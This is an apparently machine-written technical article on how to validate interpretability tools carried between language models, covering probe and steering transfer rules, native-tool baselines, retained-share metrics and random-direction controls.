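# Baselines and controls for showing that an interpretability tool works on a new model

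## What it means to carry an interpretability tool to another model

Interpretability research studies the internal workings of neural networks to explain, and sometimes control, what they do. Much of the work on language models relies on small tools built for one particular model. A probe detects whether a concept is present in the model's internal state. A steering vector pushes that state towards some behaviour. A sparse autoencoder breaks the state into many separate parts that people can try to name. None of these tools runs on a different model, and rebuilding them for every new release takes a lot of work. Researchers have therefore begun to translate them by fitting a function that maps one model's internal states to another's, then using it to convert the tool.

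The *source model* is the model the researcher built the tool on, and the *target model* is the model the tool is carried to. The function between the two models is the *map*. A *transferred tool* is one that has gone through the map, while a *native tool* is the same kind of tool trained directly on the target model. A transferred tool can score well for reasons unrelated to the source model, so a good score doesn't by itself show that the transfer worked.

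### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, a layer adds to the vector $h$ instead of replacing it:

$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + F^{\ell}(h^{\ell})$$

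Here $F^{\ell}$ is everything that layer $\ell$ computes, including what it takes from earlier tokens. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Below, an *activation* is the residual-stream vector at one token after one layer. The number of entries in this vector is the model's width, which is in the hundreds for small models and the thousands for larger ones.

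Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. One could rotate it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So two models of equal width could hold the same information, and even behave identically, while the direction for "positive sentiment" in one means nothing in particular in the other. Usually the widths differ, and then a vector from one model has the wrong number of entries for the other.

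### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A *linear probe* is a vector $w$ that turns an activation into a score:

$$s(h) = w^{\top} h$$

A high score means that the concept is probably present. For instance, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, build probes for truthfulness from the activations of true and false answers to the same questions. They judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it.

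A *steering vector* $v$ goes into the activation while the model is running, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

$v$ is usually a difference of means. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) average the last-token activations over prompts that show a behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not.

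A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

The numbers $f_i(h)$ are the *features*. There are many more features than entries in the activation, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given input. The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero, $d_i$ is feature $i$'s direction, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of $h$. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the directions in $W_e$, which detect features, from the directions $d_i$, which represent them. A sparse autoencoder is therefore something like a large set of probes joined to a large set of steering vectors, so the rules for carrying probes and steering vectors to another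 model both apply to it.

### Fitting the map

To fit a map, a researcher runs the same texts through both models, records the two activations for each text, and looks for the function that best predicts one from the other. Write $h_A$ for the source activation and $h_B$ for the target activation. Ridge regression chooses a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{texts}} \lVert h_B - M h_A - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_F^2$$

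where the last term penalises large entries in $M$. The penalty matters because the matrix is enormous. Between two models of width 4,000 it has 16 million entries, and Sadeghi and Becker fit theirs on 12,800 short texts, with $\lambda$ chosen on 3,200 others.

Orthogonal Procrustes is much more restrictive, allowing only a rotation (possibly with a reflection), which preserves every length and angle. The best-fitting map has a closed form, found by centring both sets of activations, taking the singular value decomposition $U S V^{\top}$ of their cross-covariance, and discarding the stretching factors $S$ to get $Q = U V^{\top}$. Where the widths differ, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, pad the shorter vectors with zeros, while Sadeghi and Becker use a rectangular $Q$ for the same purpose. Procrustes can also be applied to data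 other than activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a Procrustes map fitted on paired vectors for individual concepts, then tested on concepts outside the fitting set.

The choice of texts used to fit the map also affects what a later success can show. Sadeghi and Becker use encyclopaedia sentences with no concept labels, so the map cannot have picked up the concept from the fitting data. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) by default fits the map on the texts that define the concept, and separately checks whether a map fitted on another concept's texts also works.

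Carrying a tool to another model also requires deciding which layers to pair. Most studies pair them by relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, use the layer about 44% of the way up, which is layer 14 of 32 in their Llama and Qwen models and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in one model and search the other for the layer whose activations correlate with it best. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learn the pairing from data, matching each layer of the receiving model to a weighted mixture of the other model's layers. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, this reconstructed activations better than the fixed pairings did. Restricting each layer to a single partner lowered all their retrieval scores, which use nearest neighbours to test the mapped activations, so a one-to-one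 pairing apparently loses some information. When a transfer fails, the researcher may therefore have paired the wrong layers, even if both models represent the concept similarly.

Tokens need to be paired too. Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so every token supplies a matched pair. Models from different families split text in different places, so researchers usually use only the last token of each text, which is also the only position with access to the whole prompt. Sadeghi and Becker get two pairs from each sentence by feeding in the full sentence and its first half, cut at a word boundary so that the last token belongs to the same word in every model.

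### Two rules for carrying a direction

Suppose now that the researcher has fitted a map in each direction:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx N h_B + c$$

A steering vector is a displacement. It takes the source activation from $h_A$ to $h_A + v$. The corresponding move in the target model is the difference between the images of those two points:

$$\big(M(h_A + v) + b\big) - \big(M h_A + b\big) = M v$$

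The offset cancels. A steering vector therefore goes forward through the source-to-target matrix, and the transferred vector is $Mv$.

A probe is a scoring function, and the transferred version should give a target activation the score that the original probe would give to the matching source activation. The researcher has only $h_B$ to work with, so the reverse map has to supply the source activation:

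$$w^{\top} h_A \approx w^{\top}(N h_B + c) = (N^{\top} w)^{\top} h_B + w^{\top} c$$

The last term is the same for every text, so it does not change the AUROC. The transferred probe is therefore $N^{\top} w$, the original probe multiplied by the transpose of the *target-to-source* matrix. Sadeghi and Becker call these two rules the steering law and the probe law, and credit them to Chen and colleagues.

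A toy case with two dimensions shows how much rides on the difference. Let the source model store the sentiment $x$ and the formality $y$ of a text as $h_A = (x, y)$, and let the target model store the same two facts as $h_B = (x + y,\; y)$. The maps are then exact:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the source model, the direction $(1, 0)$ is both the sentiment probe and the sentiment steering vector. A cheerful chat message has sentiment 1 and formality −3, and a cold official letter has sentiment −1 and formality 3. In the target model, their representations are $(-2, -3)$ and $(2, 3)$, respectively.

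The probe rule gives $N^{\top}(1,0) = (1, -1)$, which scores the message at $-2 + 3 = 1$ and the letter at $2 - 3 = -1$, just as in the source model. The steering rule gives $M(1,0) = (1, 0)$. Used as a probe, that vector scores the message at $-2$ and the letter at $2$, wrongly rating the icy letter as more cheerful than the message.

The reverse is true for steering. Adding $(1, 0)$ to a target activation raises sentiment by one and leaves formality unchanged. Adding the probe's vector $(1, -1)$ raises sentiment by two and lowers formality by one. Reducing the strength would correct the overshoot in sentiment, but the text would still become less formal. On real models, too, Sadeghi and Becker found that using the wrong rule can eliminate most of a probe's performance.

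Both rules produce the same vector when the map is a rotation. If $M = R$ and $R^{\top} R = I$, the reverse map is $N = R^{\top}$, so $N^{\top} = R = M$. The rules give different vectors when the map stretches or shears the space, and a regression is free to do both. Researchers who use Procrustes can therefore carry one vector and use it in either role, while those who use ridge regression have to fit both maps and report which one they used where. They fit the reverse map with a separate regression rather than inverting $M$, which has no inverse when the widths differ. Chen and colleagues, however, train their two maps together, with a penalty for failing to undo each other.

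Published practice does not always follow the derivation. Bello and colleagues transfer a steering vector $v$ as $Mv + b$, keeping the offset $b$. Every transferred vector then contains $b$, whatever the concept, and $b$ may cause part of the vector's effect on the target model. A control direction sent through the same formula would also contain $b$, so in that design comparing with such controls is more informative than comparing with the unsteered model.

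Nonlinear maps have no single matrix to transpose. The map of Sudakov and colleagues includes a small nonlinear network. To use a probe, they convert each new activation into the space of the model the probe was trained on and apply the probe there. (They call that model the target, the reverse of the usage here.) For a linear map, this is equivalent to the probe rule.

### From model stitching to transferred tools

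The idea comes from computer vision. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another through a trained "stitching layer" and tested whether the hybrid classified images as well as the originals. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a general method for comparing networks. Maiorca and colleagues then showed that closed-form maps fitted on paired samples could replace the trained layer. On the image set CIFAR-10, linear classifiers averaged 93% accuracy on rotated activations from other networks, compared with 95% on their own network's activations and 16% on other networks' activations without a map.

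In 2025 several groups applied the idea to steering vectors in language models. Bello and colleagues carried vectors from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues used ordinary least squares to carry them between Llama and Qwen models. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found that token embeddings often have similar relative positions in models of the same family. They fitted a map on the output-side vectors of 100,000 tokens, without using any texts, and used it to carry steering vectors from intermediate layers. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) mainly used a nonlinear map and reported mixed or negative results for affine ones. Chen and colleagues carried the widest range of tools, covering all three kinds, but only within model families.

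In stitching, a flexible enough connecting layer might produce the good result by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching an untrained network underneath a trained one. Performance fell sharply, so their layer could not create information that was not there. But Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, fed the features of a trained network into the upper layers of a randomly initialised one and lost only 3% in relative accuracy, even though the receiving layers had learned nothing for the features to match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also obtained high accuracy between layers that lay far apart, and suspect that the stitch finds some other representation that happens to work. Maps fitted only to predict activations are less able to do this, because the fit does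 not reward correct answers on the task, though they still have millions of free parameters.

### What a researcher may claim

A researcher may want to claim that a transferred tool *reads a concept* in the target model. The evidence is a probe's score on labelled examples, but the score may be high because the concept is easy to read in that model. If many directions in the target model separate the examples, or if the map was fitted on texts full of the concept, a transferred probe can score well with little or no help from the source model's probe.

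To claim that a tool *changes a behaviour*, a researcher has to rule out a different explanation, which is that adding any vector of the same size would have changed it too. A large vector disrupts the model, which may then stop refusing requests or stop answering questions on which its confidence was low. The researcher therefore has to show that the tool's direction has an effect that other directions don't have when they do the same damage to the rest of the model's output.

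Researchers usually claim that a sparse autoencoder decomposes activations into meaningful features, and their evidence is often its reconstruction error. After transfer, a low error may be due more to the maps that carry activations between the two models than to the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues mapped activations from the larger model in each pair to the smaller one and back, without an autoencoder, and the larger model's next-token prediction loss rose by 1.4% for a GPT-2 pair and 13% for a Gemma pair. Much of an activation therefore survives the round trip without being decomposed into features.

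## Training a native tool on the target model as the upper reference

To measure how much performance a probe loses in transfer, someone has to train a native probe on the target model for comparison. Suppose a transferred probe for sarcasm gets an AUROC of 0.77 on the target model. If a native probe gets 0.98, the transfer has lost a lot. If it gets only 0.78, the transfer has lost almost nothing, and sarcasm is hard to read from that model.

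Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tested probes from other model families on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. The probes got AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78 for telling angry texts from joyful ones and 0.99 or 1.00 for toxicity, but the paper reports no native probes. The emotion scores are so similar across the four models that the task may simply be hard, and a native probe would have shown whether it is. Sudakov and colleagues compare ways of transferring a probe for wrong answers, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.69, and also give no native score. Their method beats the alternatives, but 0.69 could be close to the best possible score or far below it.

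The source tool also has to work on the source model, so anyone reporting a transferred score should include the tool's score there. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) studies transfer between languages within one multilingual model, using probes for subject-verb agreement in 17 languages. Four of the probes were at or below chance in their own language, so their accuracy on other languages does not measure transfer.

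### Giving both tools the same chances

A native tool that nobody has tuned is easy to beat. The researcher should build it from the same labelled texts as the source tool and test both on the same held-out texts. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) did this for steering in *Atlas-Alignment*. Their source is a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B whose features already have descriptions, and their target is Llama 3.1 8B. A language model wrote 136 to 171 texts for each of ten concepts, such as gardening and video games. To compute a concept's vector in each model, Puri and colleagues took the mean activation over that concept's texts and subtracted the mean over the other concepts' texts. The native and transferred vectors therefore share the same texts and method, and differ only in the model used to compute them and the map used for the transfer.

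Layer choice is harder to make fair. Kim and Han picked the layer in each model at which the models' directions were most similar. That is sensible for transfer, but Mistral's native vector might have steered better at another layer. It would be fairer to give each tool its own best layer, chosen from the same candidates on the same validation examples. A second comparison at a shared layer is also useful because it leaves the map as the main difference between the tools.

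For steering, the researcher also has to search for the best strength. Both vectors should first be scaled to the same length, since otherwise a strength of 5 changes the activations by a different amount for each. The search should use prompts that are not in the final test, as Sudakov and colleagues do when they suppress refusals. In their validation results, 6 of the 42 model pairs did best with a positive coefficient under their own method, although negative coefficients should be the ones that suppress refusal. In those pairs the vector was probably not acting as a refusal direction, so researchers should report the sign of the coefficient along with its strength.

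Puri and colleagues report the best score over ten strengths, chosen on the same prompts they use for reporting. If the ten scores differed only by independent noise, the best would be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above their common mean. This makes the scores somewhat too high for the native, transferred and random vectors alike, so the comparison among them is still roughly fair.

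A researcher could also apply both vectors at the native vector's best strength. This keeps the size of the intervention equal, but the transferred vector may then score low only because it needed a larger one. The tuning budget covers every other setting the researcher tries. If the transferred tool is the best of 18 combinations of three layer pairings and six ridge penalties, the native tool should get 18 attempts as well.

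Native tools also differ from one another. A difference of means has no random initialisation, so a new seed matters only if it changes which labelled texts go into the vector. That can matter a great deal. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the class means, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations within each class, and $n$ the number of texts per class. The estimate is $\Delta + \varepsilon$, where

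$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}$$

If this error spreads over thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to $\Delta$ and to the error in any independent estimate. Two native vectors built from separate sets of texts then have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n}$$

If $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is 25 times $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$, the two native vectors have a similarity of 0.67 with 100 texts per class, but only 0.17 with 10. With 100 texts per class, a transferred vector with a similarity of 0.6 to the native one is nearly as close to it as a second native vector would be.

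The same goes for scores. If five native probes trained on different samples range from 0.94 to 0.97, a transferred probe at 0.945 is within the native range. The reference should be the average of the five, reported with the range. Taking the best of the five would again be choosing on noise. Sudakov and colleagues train every map with three seeds, which covers the variation from fitting the map, but the native tool needs its own repeats.

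### A native tool with only a few labels

A fully trained native tool shows how much the transfer lost, but users want to know whether transfer was better than what they could have done without it.

Labels such as "this review is positive" describe the text rather than the model, so anyone who still has the labelled texts behind the source tool can often build a native tool in minutes by running them through the target model. Puri and colleagues needed at most 171 texts per concept for their native vectors, compared with 500,000 to fit the map. The map's texts need no labels, and one map can transfer thousands of concepts, so the work per concept may still be small, but the native tool takes less work for a single concept.

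Transfer is more useful when the labelled texts are lost or private, or when the labels depend on the model. For example, the labels for the wrong-answer probes of Sudakov and colleagues record whether a particular model answered a trivia question correctly, so a new model needs new answers and new labels.

In such cases the realistic comparison is with a native tool trained on the few labels that a user would have. The researcher can train native probes on 5, 10, 20 and 50 labelled examples, with many random draws at each size, and find where their average score passes the transferred probe's. If this happens at 12 examples, the transfer has saved the user 12 labels, which may not justify fitting a map. The researcher must also choose the layer and the penalty using only those few labels, or use defaults. Choosing them on a validation set of 3,000 labelled texts would give the native probe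 the benefit of labels that the user doesn't have.

Chen and colleagues transferred sparse autoencoder features from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one and trained probes on between 1 and 50 of the features. On most of their eight datasets, the source probe worked on the transferred features without retraining, clearly better than a probe on random features, but it did badly on the code and language datasets. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features raised its score to about the native level, so the features still contained the information and the poor scores came from the old probe weights. Retraining requires labelled activations from the target model, so the fair comparison for a retrained probe is a native probe trained with the same labels.

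Chen and colleagues also tried steering Gemma models to follow formatting instructions, and the transferred vector never beat the native one. Some of these vectors were computed from about ten pairs of prompts, and the researchers suspect that transfer compounded the noise. The source and target vectors both came from the same small sample, whereas the case for transfer is strongest when the source tool was trained on many labels and the target has few.

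### Computing the retained share

Write $T$ for the transferred tool's score, $N$ for the native tool's and $L$ for the lower reference. The *retained share* is

$$\frac{T - L}{N - L}$$

The normalized score is 0 when the transferred tool does no better than the lower reference $L$, and 1 when it matches the native tool. For a probe, $L$ can be the chance AUROC of 0.5 or the average score of random directions. For steering, it can be the model's behaviour without steering or with a random vector. Sadeghi and Becker use chance for probes, and decided in advance to count scores of 0.8 or more as strong sharing and scores below 0.5 as weak sharing.

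Take a native probe with an AUROC of 0.96 and a transferred one with 0.88:

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.50}{0.96 - 0.50} = \frac{0.38}{0.46} \approx 0.83$$

These AUROCs mean that the transferred probe puts 12% of pairs of a positive and a negative example in the wrong order, three times the native probe's 4%, so the 17% loss is less modest than it sounds.

The discrepancy arises because AUROC cannot go above 1. Close to that ceiling, the two classes have to move much further apart to gain another point. Signal detection theory has a measure with no ceiling, $d'$ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the classes' mean scores in units of their standard deviation. Suppose that the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one then has mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$.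 AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The native probe has a $d'$ of 2.48 and the transferred one 1.66. Chance corresponds to zero, so the retained share is $1.66/2.48$, or about 67%. An extra 0.81 of $d'$ takes a probe from 0.88 to 0.96, while the same amount again takes it only from 0.96 to 0.99.

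The choice of scale hardly matters far from the ceiling. With a native AUROC of 0.70 and a transferred one of 0.65, the share is 75% above chance and 73% in $d'$. Near the ceiling, $d'$ is less reliable because it assumes normal distributions and is infinite at an AUROC of exactly 1. Kim and Han report several AUROCs that round to 1.00 on 100 test examples per class, which don't give a useful $d'$. A harder or larger test set would help more than a different formula.

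AUROC is probably the better scale for someone who will use the probe to rank texts, because it directly gives the proportion of pairs in the wrong order. $d'$ is better for measuring how much of the separation between the classes survived. The scale should be chosen before anyone sees the scores, because the choice can determine whether the tool passes. With a threshold of 80%, for example, a score of 83% passes and 67% doesn't.

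### When the native tool barely works

The retained share is unreliable when $N$ is close to $L$. With 100 test texts per class, the AUROC of a probe that is no better than chance has a standard deviation of about 0.04. A native probe at 0.53 and a transferred one at 0.56 may therefore both be no better than chance, but the formula gives a retained share of 200%.

The steering results of Kim and Han contain real cases. Their method does not fit a map by regression. They run 300 "anchor" prompts through every model and describe each direction by its cosine similarity to the 300 anchor activations, which makes directions from different models comparable. They average these descriptions over four source models, then use the result as weights for adding up the target model's own anchor activations. (With a single source, this amounts to multiplying the source direction by the cross-covariance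 of the normalised anchor activations. Procrustes starts from much the same matrix, but throws away the stretching.)

With Mistral as the target, they compared the resulting vector with a native vector from 100 prompt pairs and with one random vector. Each score below is the behaviour at strength +5 minus the behaviour at strength −5, and the retained share is calculated from these scores.

| Behaviour | Native | Transferred | Random | Retained share |
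|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.31 | +0.22 | +0.03 | 68% |
| Sentiment | +0.50 | +0.23 | +0.07 | 37% |
| Emotion (anger minus joy) | +1.17 | +0.53 | −0.12 | 50% |
| Gender bias | −0.08 | +0.12 | +0.09 | −18% |
| Race bias | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.09 | 90% |

Race bias has the highest share in the table, but neither vector steered it. With the native vector, the bias rate was 0.56 at −5, 0.25 without steering and 0.55 at +5, so steering in either direction made the answers more biased, by almost the same amount. Kim and Han attribute this to the bias measure, not the transfer. The shares for refusal, sentiment and emotion are more meaningful because the native vector clearly changed those behaviours.

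One remedy is to set a minimum for $N - L$, the native tool's lead over the lower reference, before calculating a share. If the lead is below that minimum, only the raw scores are reported. Otherwise, the share still needs an interval, which can come from a bootstrap that resamples the test texts and recomputes $T$, $N$ and $L$ together each time, since all three scores come from the same texts and share some of their noise. If $N - L$ is zero or negative in more than a few of the resamples, the share is not worth reporting.

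### Why a transferred tool can beat the native one

The native tool is the best result of one particular recipe, and a better direction may exist in the same model, even though researchers often call the tool an upper bound.

Puri and colleagues steered Llama at five layers, one at a time. A language model judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. Their faithfulness score is the increase in the proportion of continuations that expressed it, as a percentage of the largest possible increase.

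| Layer | Native | Transferred | Random | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 | 119% |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 | 78% |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 | 71% |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 | 82% |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 | 99% |

At layer 3 the transferred vector did better, but the native vector was also at its weakest there. Each score is based on ten concepts and 32 prompts, or 320 continuations per strength, so its standard error is roughly two points and a lead of 2.8 points could easily be luck. On the study's second measure, the activity of the relevant autoencoder features when Gemma processes the continuations, the native vector did better at layer 3 and the transferred one did better at layer 12.

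The summary figure depends on how one treats the layers. Averaging the five shares gives 90%, while averaging the scores before dividing gives 84%. A user would steer at the layer that works best, which is layer 19 for the native vector and layer 12 for the transferred one. Comparing those two scores gives only 72%. All three calculations are valid, but the last best reflects what a user would lose by not building the native vector.

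These scores may not be stable. Random directions scored 2.6 here, but 7.4 at layer 30 in another experiment in the same study with the same ten concepts. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of the average 5.6-point gap between the native and transferred vectors would remain.

Kim and Han found a clearer lead for the transferred vector on refusal prompts from outside the data that defined the direction. On JailbreakBench, a set of requests for testing safety training, the refusal rate at strength +5 was 0.65 with the transferred vector, 0.54 with the native one and 0.47 with the random one. The retained share at that strength is about 257%. Over the full range from −5 to +5, which the table above uses, it is 97%, because the native vector was better at removing refusals. They suggest that a direction averaged over several models generalises better than one from the target alone.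 This is plausible, since averaging removes some of each model's noise and quirks. But their scorer counts a response as a refusal whenever a safety classifier labels it safe, so incoherent responses could also count.

The largest reversals are in the language-steering experiment of Chen and colleagues, who tried to make Gemma models answer English prompts in 20 other languages. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the native French vector produced French in 9% of responses, while the vector transferred from the 2-billion-parameter model did so in 69%. The corresponding rates for Italian were 7% and 56%, and the gaps for Dutch and Portuguese were similar. With 163 prompts per language, chance can't explain differences of that size.

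The 9-billion-parameter model could evidently answer in French when steered at that layer, so the native result was far below what was possible. Chen and colleagues set the activation's component along each vector to its average value on text in the desired language, rather than searching for a steering strength. The transferred vector worked under the same rule at the same layer, which suggests that the problem was the native French vector or the value the rule gave it. Here, a retained share of over 700% mainly indicates that the native vector needs fixing.

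### What averages and clipped ratios hide

For each language, Chen and colleagues divided the transferred rate by the native rate and clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1. They counted 0/0 as 0 and infinity as 1. They found that the ratios cluster near 0 and near 1, and concluded that transfer works well for some languages and poorly for others.

Their published rates support this for transfer from the larger model to the smaller one. All 20 native vectors worked to some extent on the smaller model, with rates from 19% to 85%. The transferred vectors kept more than 80% of the native rate for six languages, including German, Spanish and French, but less than 10% for eight others, including Hungarian and Latvian. The average share kept was 42%, and no language was within ten percentage points of it.

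When vectors are transferred from the smaller model to the larger, the ratios also cluster at 1, but for a different reason. Six languages have a clipped ratio of exactly 1, and the native vector reached no more than 9% in any of them. In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the transferred vector did far better than a poor native one. In Polish, each vector produced about one Polish response in 163 attempts. In Romanian, the native vector produced no Romanian responses and the transferred one produced one or two. Lithuanian and Latvian, where neither vector produced anything, count as 0. So does Czech, where the native vector reached 55% and the transferred one failed completely.

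The rates for the 9-billion-parameter model can therefore yield almost any average:

| Method | Average retained share |
|---|---|
| Clip each ratio, then average | about 45% |
| Average the unclipped ratios, leaving out those with a native rate of zero | about 190% |
| Average the rates, then divide | about 71% |
| Average only the ten languages with a native rate of at least 20% | about 25% |

(The rate without steering was at most 1% in every language, so leaving out the lower reference makes little difference here.)

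The last method avoids tiny denominators by dropping the languages that have them, but it also drops French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, in which the transferred vector had some of its best results. The raw rates are easier to interpret. The transferred vector produced the right language more than half the time in six of the 20 languages and less than 5% of the time in twelve. Chen and colleagues also found that the transferred vector did better, relative to the native vector, for languages that are common in web text.

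Averages over model pairs have a similar weakness. Sudakov and colleagues report the mean success of refusal suppression over all pairs of models, with the unsteered rate as a lower bound and a native tool as an upper bound. Including both references is a strength of their design. But a method that works almost perfectly on half the pairs and fails on the rest could have the same mean as one that works moderately well on all of them, so the mean may be a poor guide for a user, who has only one pair.

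A scatter plot avoids most of this. Each point is a concept or model pair, with the native score on the horizontal axis, the transferred score on the vertical axis and an interval for each score. Points near the diagonal are successful transfers if they are far from the origin. Points near the origin mean neither tool worked. If a point is well above the diagonal, like French, the researcher should check its native tool before calculating a share.

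## Random directions as a lower reference

The retained share needs a lower reference as well as a native score. For steering, random directions are a better lower reference than the model's unsteered behaviour. Comparing with unsteered behaviour attributes every effect of changing the activations to the vector's particular direction, including effects that a random direction would also produce.

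In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model while it wrote stories. They took the steering direction from a probe for social events, such as a change in the relationship between two characters. Without steering, about 39% of the events in a story were social. Subtracting the direction lowered this by 24 percentage points, but adding a random vector of the same length lowered it by almost 7. More than a quarter of the apparent suppression can therefore be explained without a social direction. The random vector's effect was about 3 points at half that length and 8 at twice that length.

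Adding the social direction raised the share by 17 points over the unsteered model and by 24 points over the model steered with a random vector. Comparing only with the unsteered model therefore overstated the suppression and understated the increase.

The size of the perturbation matters because small changes to an activation have little effect on the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes moving activations gradually towards random targets. The model's predictions hardly changed at first, then changed sharply. Doubling a vector's strength may therefore do much more than double its effect.

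Steering with random directions can have little effect or a large one, and nobody can tell in advance which will happen on a new model, so the random control has to be run each time. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, planes made from two random directions had little or no effect on five of six models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on models that grade text, in which the real vectors raised the judgement score from 3.48 to 3.82, while ten sets of random vectors of the same length all lowered it, to between 1.90 and 2.80.

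For probes, the spread of AUROCs across random directions is more informative than their average. The average is 0.5 whatever the data, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. If one random direction in five reaches an AUROC of at least 0.8, either as drawn or reversed, then a score of 0.8 is weak evidence that a probe has transferred.

### What each control direction rules out

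| Control direction | How to make it | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Draw every entry from the same normal distribution | Any push of this size would do |
| Covariance-matched random | Draw from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations | Any push along the directions in which activations usually vary would do |
| Orthogonal | Draw a random vector and remove its component along the real one | The same as for isotropic, with no accidental overlap |
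| Label-shuffled | Swap the labels at random within each pair of texts and rebuild the vector | Any vector built from these texts by this method would do |
| Wrong layer | Take the same concept's vector from another layer | The vector would work equally well from anywhere in the model |
| Wrong source | Take a vector for another concept, or from another source model | Any meaningful vector would do |

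The isotropic and orthogonal controls are nearly the same thing. Take a fixed unit vector $v$ and a random unit vector $r$ in $d$ dimensions, and choose the axes so that $v$ lies along the first one. The cosine between them is then $r_1$, the first entry of $r$. The squares of the $d$ entries add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2(r, v)] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{typical size of } \cos(r, v) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

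The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states that two random vectors in high dimensions are almost always almost orthogonal. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) drew 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B, which has a width of 5,120, and measured a typical cosine of 0.0141, compared with a predicted 0.0140. Removing such a small overlap hardly changes a random vector, so a study that tests both a random direction and a random direction made orthogonal to the tool's vector has effectively run the same control twice.

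Covariance-matched directions are a harder test than isotropic ones, because activations vary far more along some directions than others and an isotropic draw mostly misses the high-variance ones. Luo and colleagues used a simple version of this test on a steering vector meant to make a model less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with whatever the user says. They drew random directions from the span of the activations' top eight principal components, where activations vary most. These had a typical cosine of 0.34 with the steering vector. A vector lying entirely inside the span would give $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35, so the steering vector must have had about 90% of its squared length there. It still beat all 320 of these controls, though by a smaller margin than it beat the isotropic ones.

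These controls are easy to build badly. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) criticises an earlier baseline that pushed each activation towards a random one. Such a push adds the target minus the original, so it partly erases the original activation. These pushes changed the output more than pushes that didn't subtract the original, which makes the comparison unfair to the real direction. In one control, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) repeats the difference-of-means calculation on randomly paired activations, which avoids covariance estimates and gives a vector that matches the real one in everything but meaning.

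Label shuffling can produce a control vector that points in the same direction as the real one, or directly opposite. Each pair of texts gives an activation difference $d_i$, and the real vector is the average of these differences. Shuffling gives each $d_i$ a random sign before averaging. If every $d_i$ were the same vector $d$, the shuffled average would be short because the signs mostly cancel, but it would still point along $d$ or $-d$. Scaling it to the real vector's length would give the real vector or its reverse.

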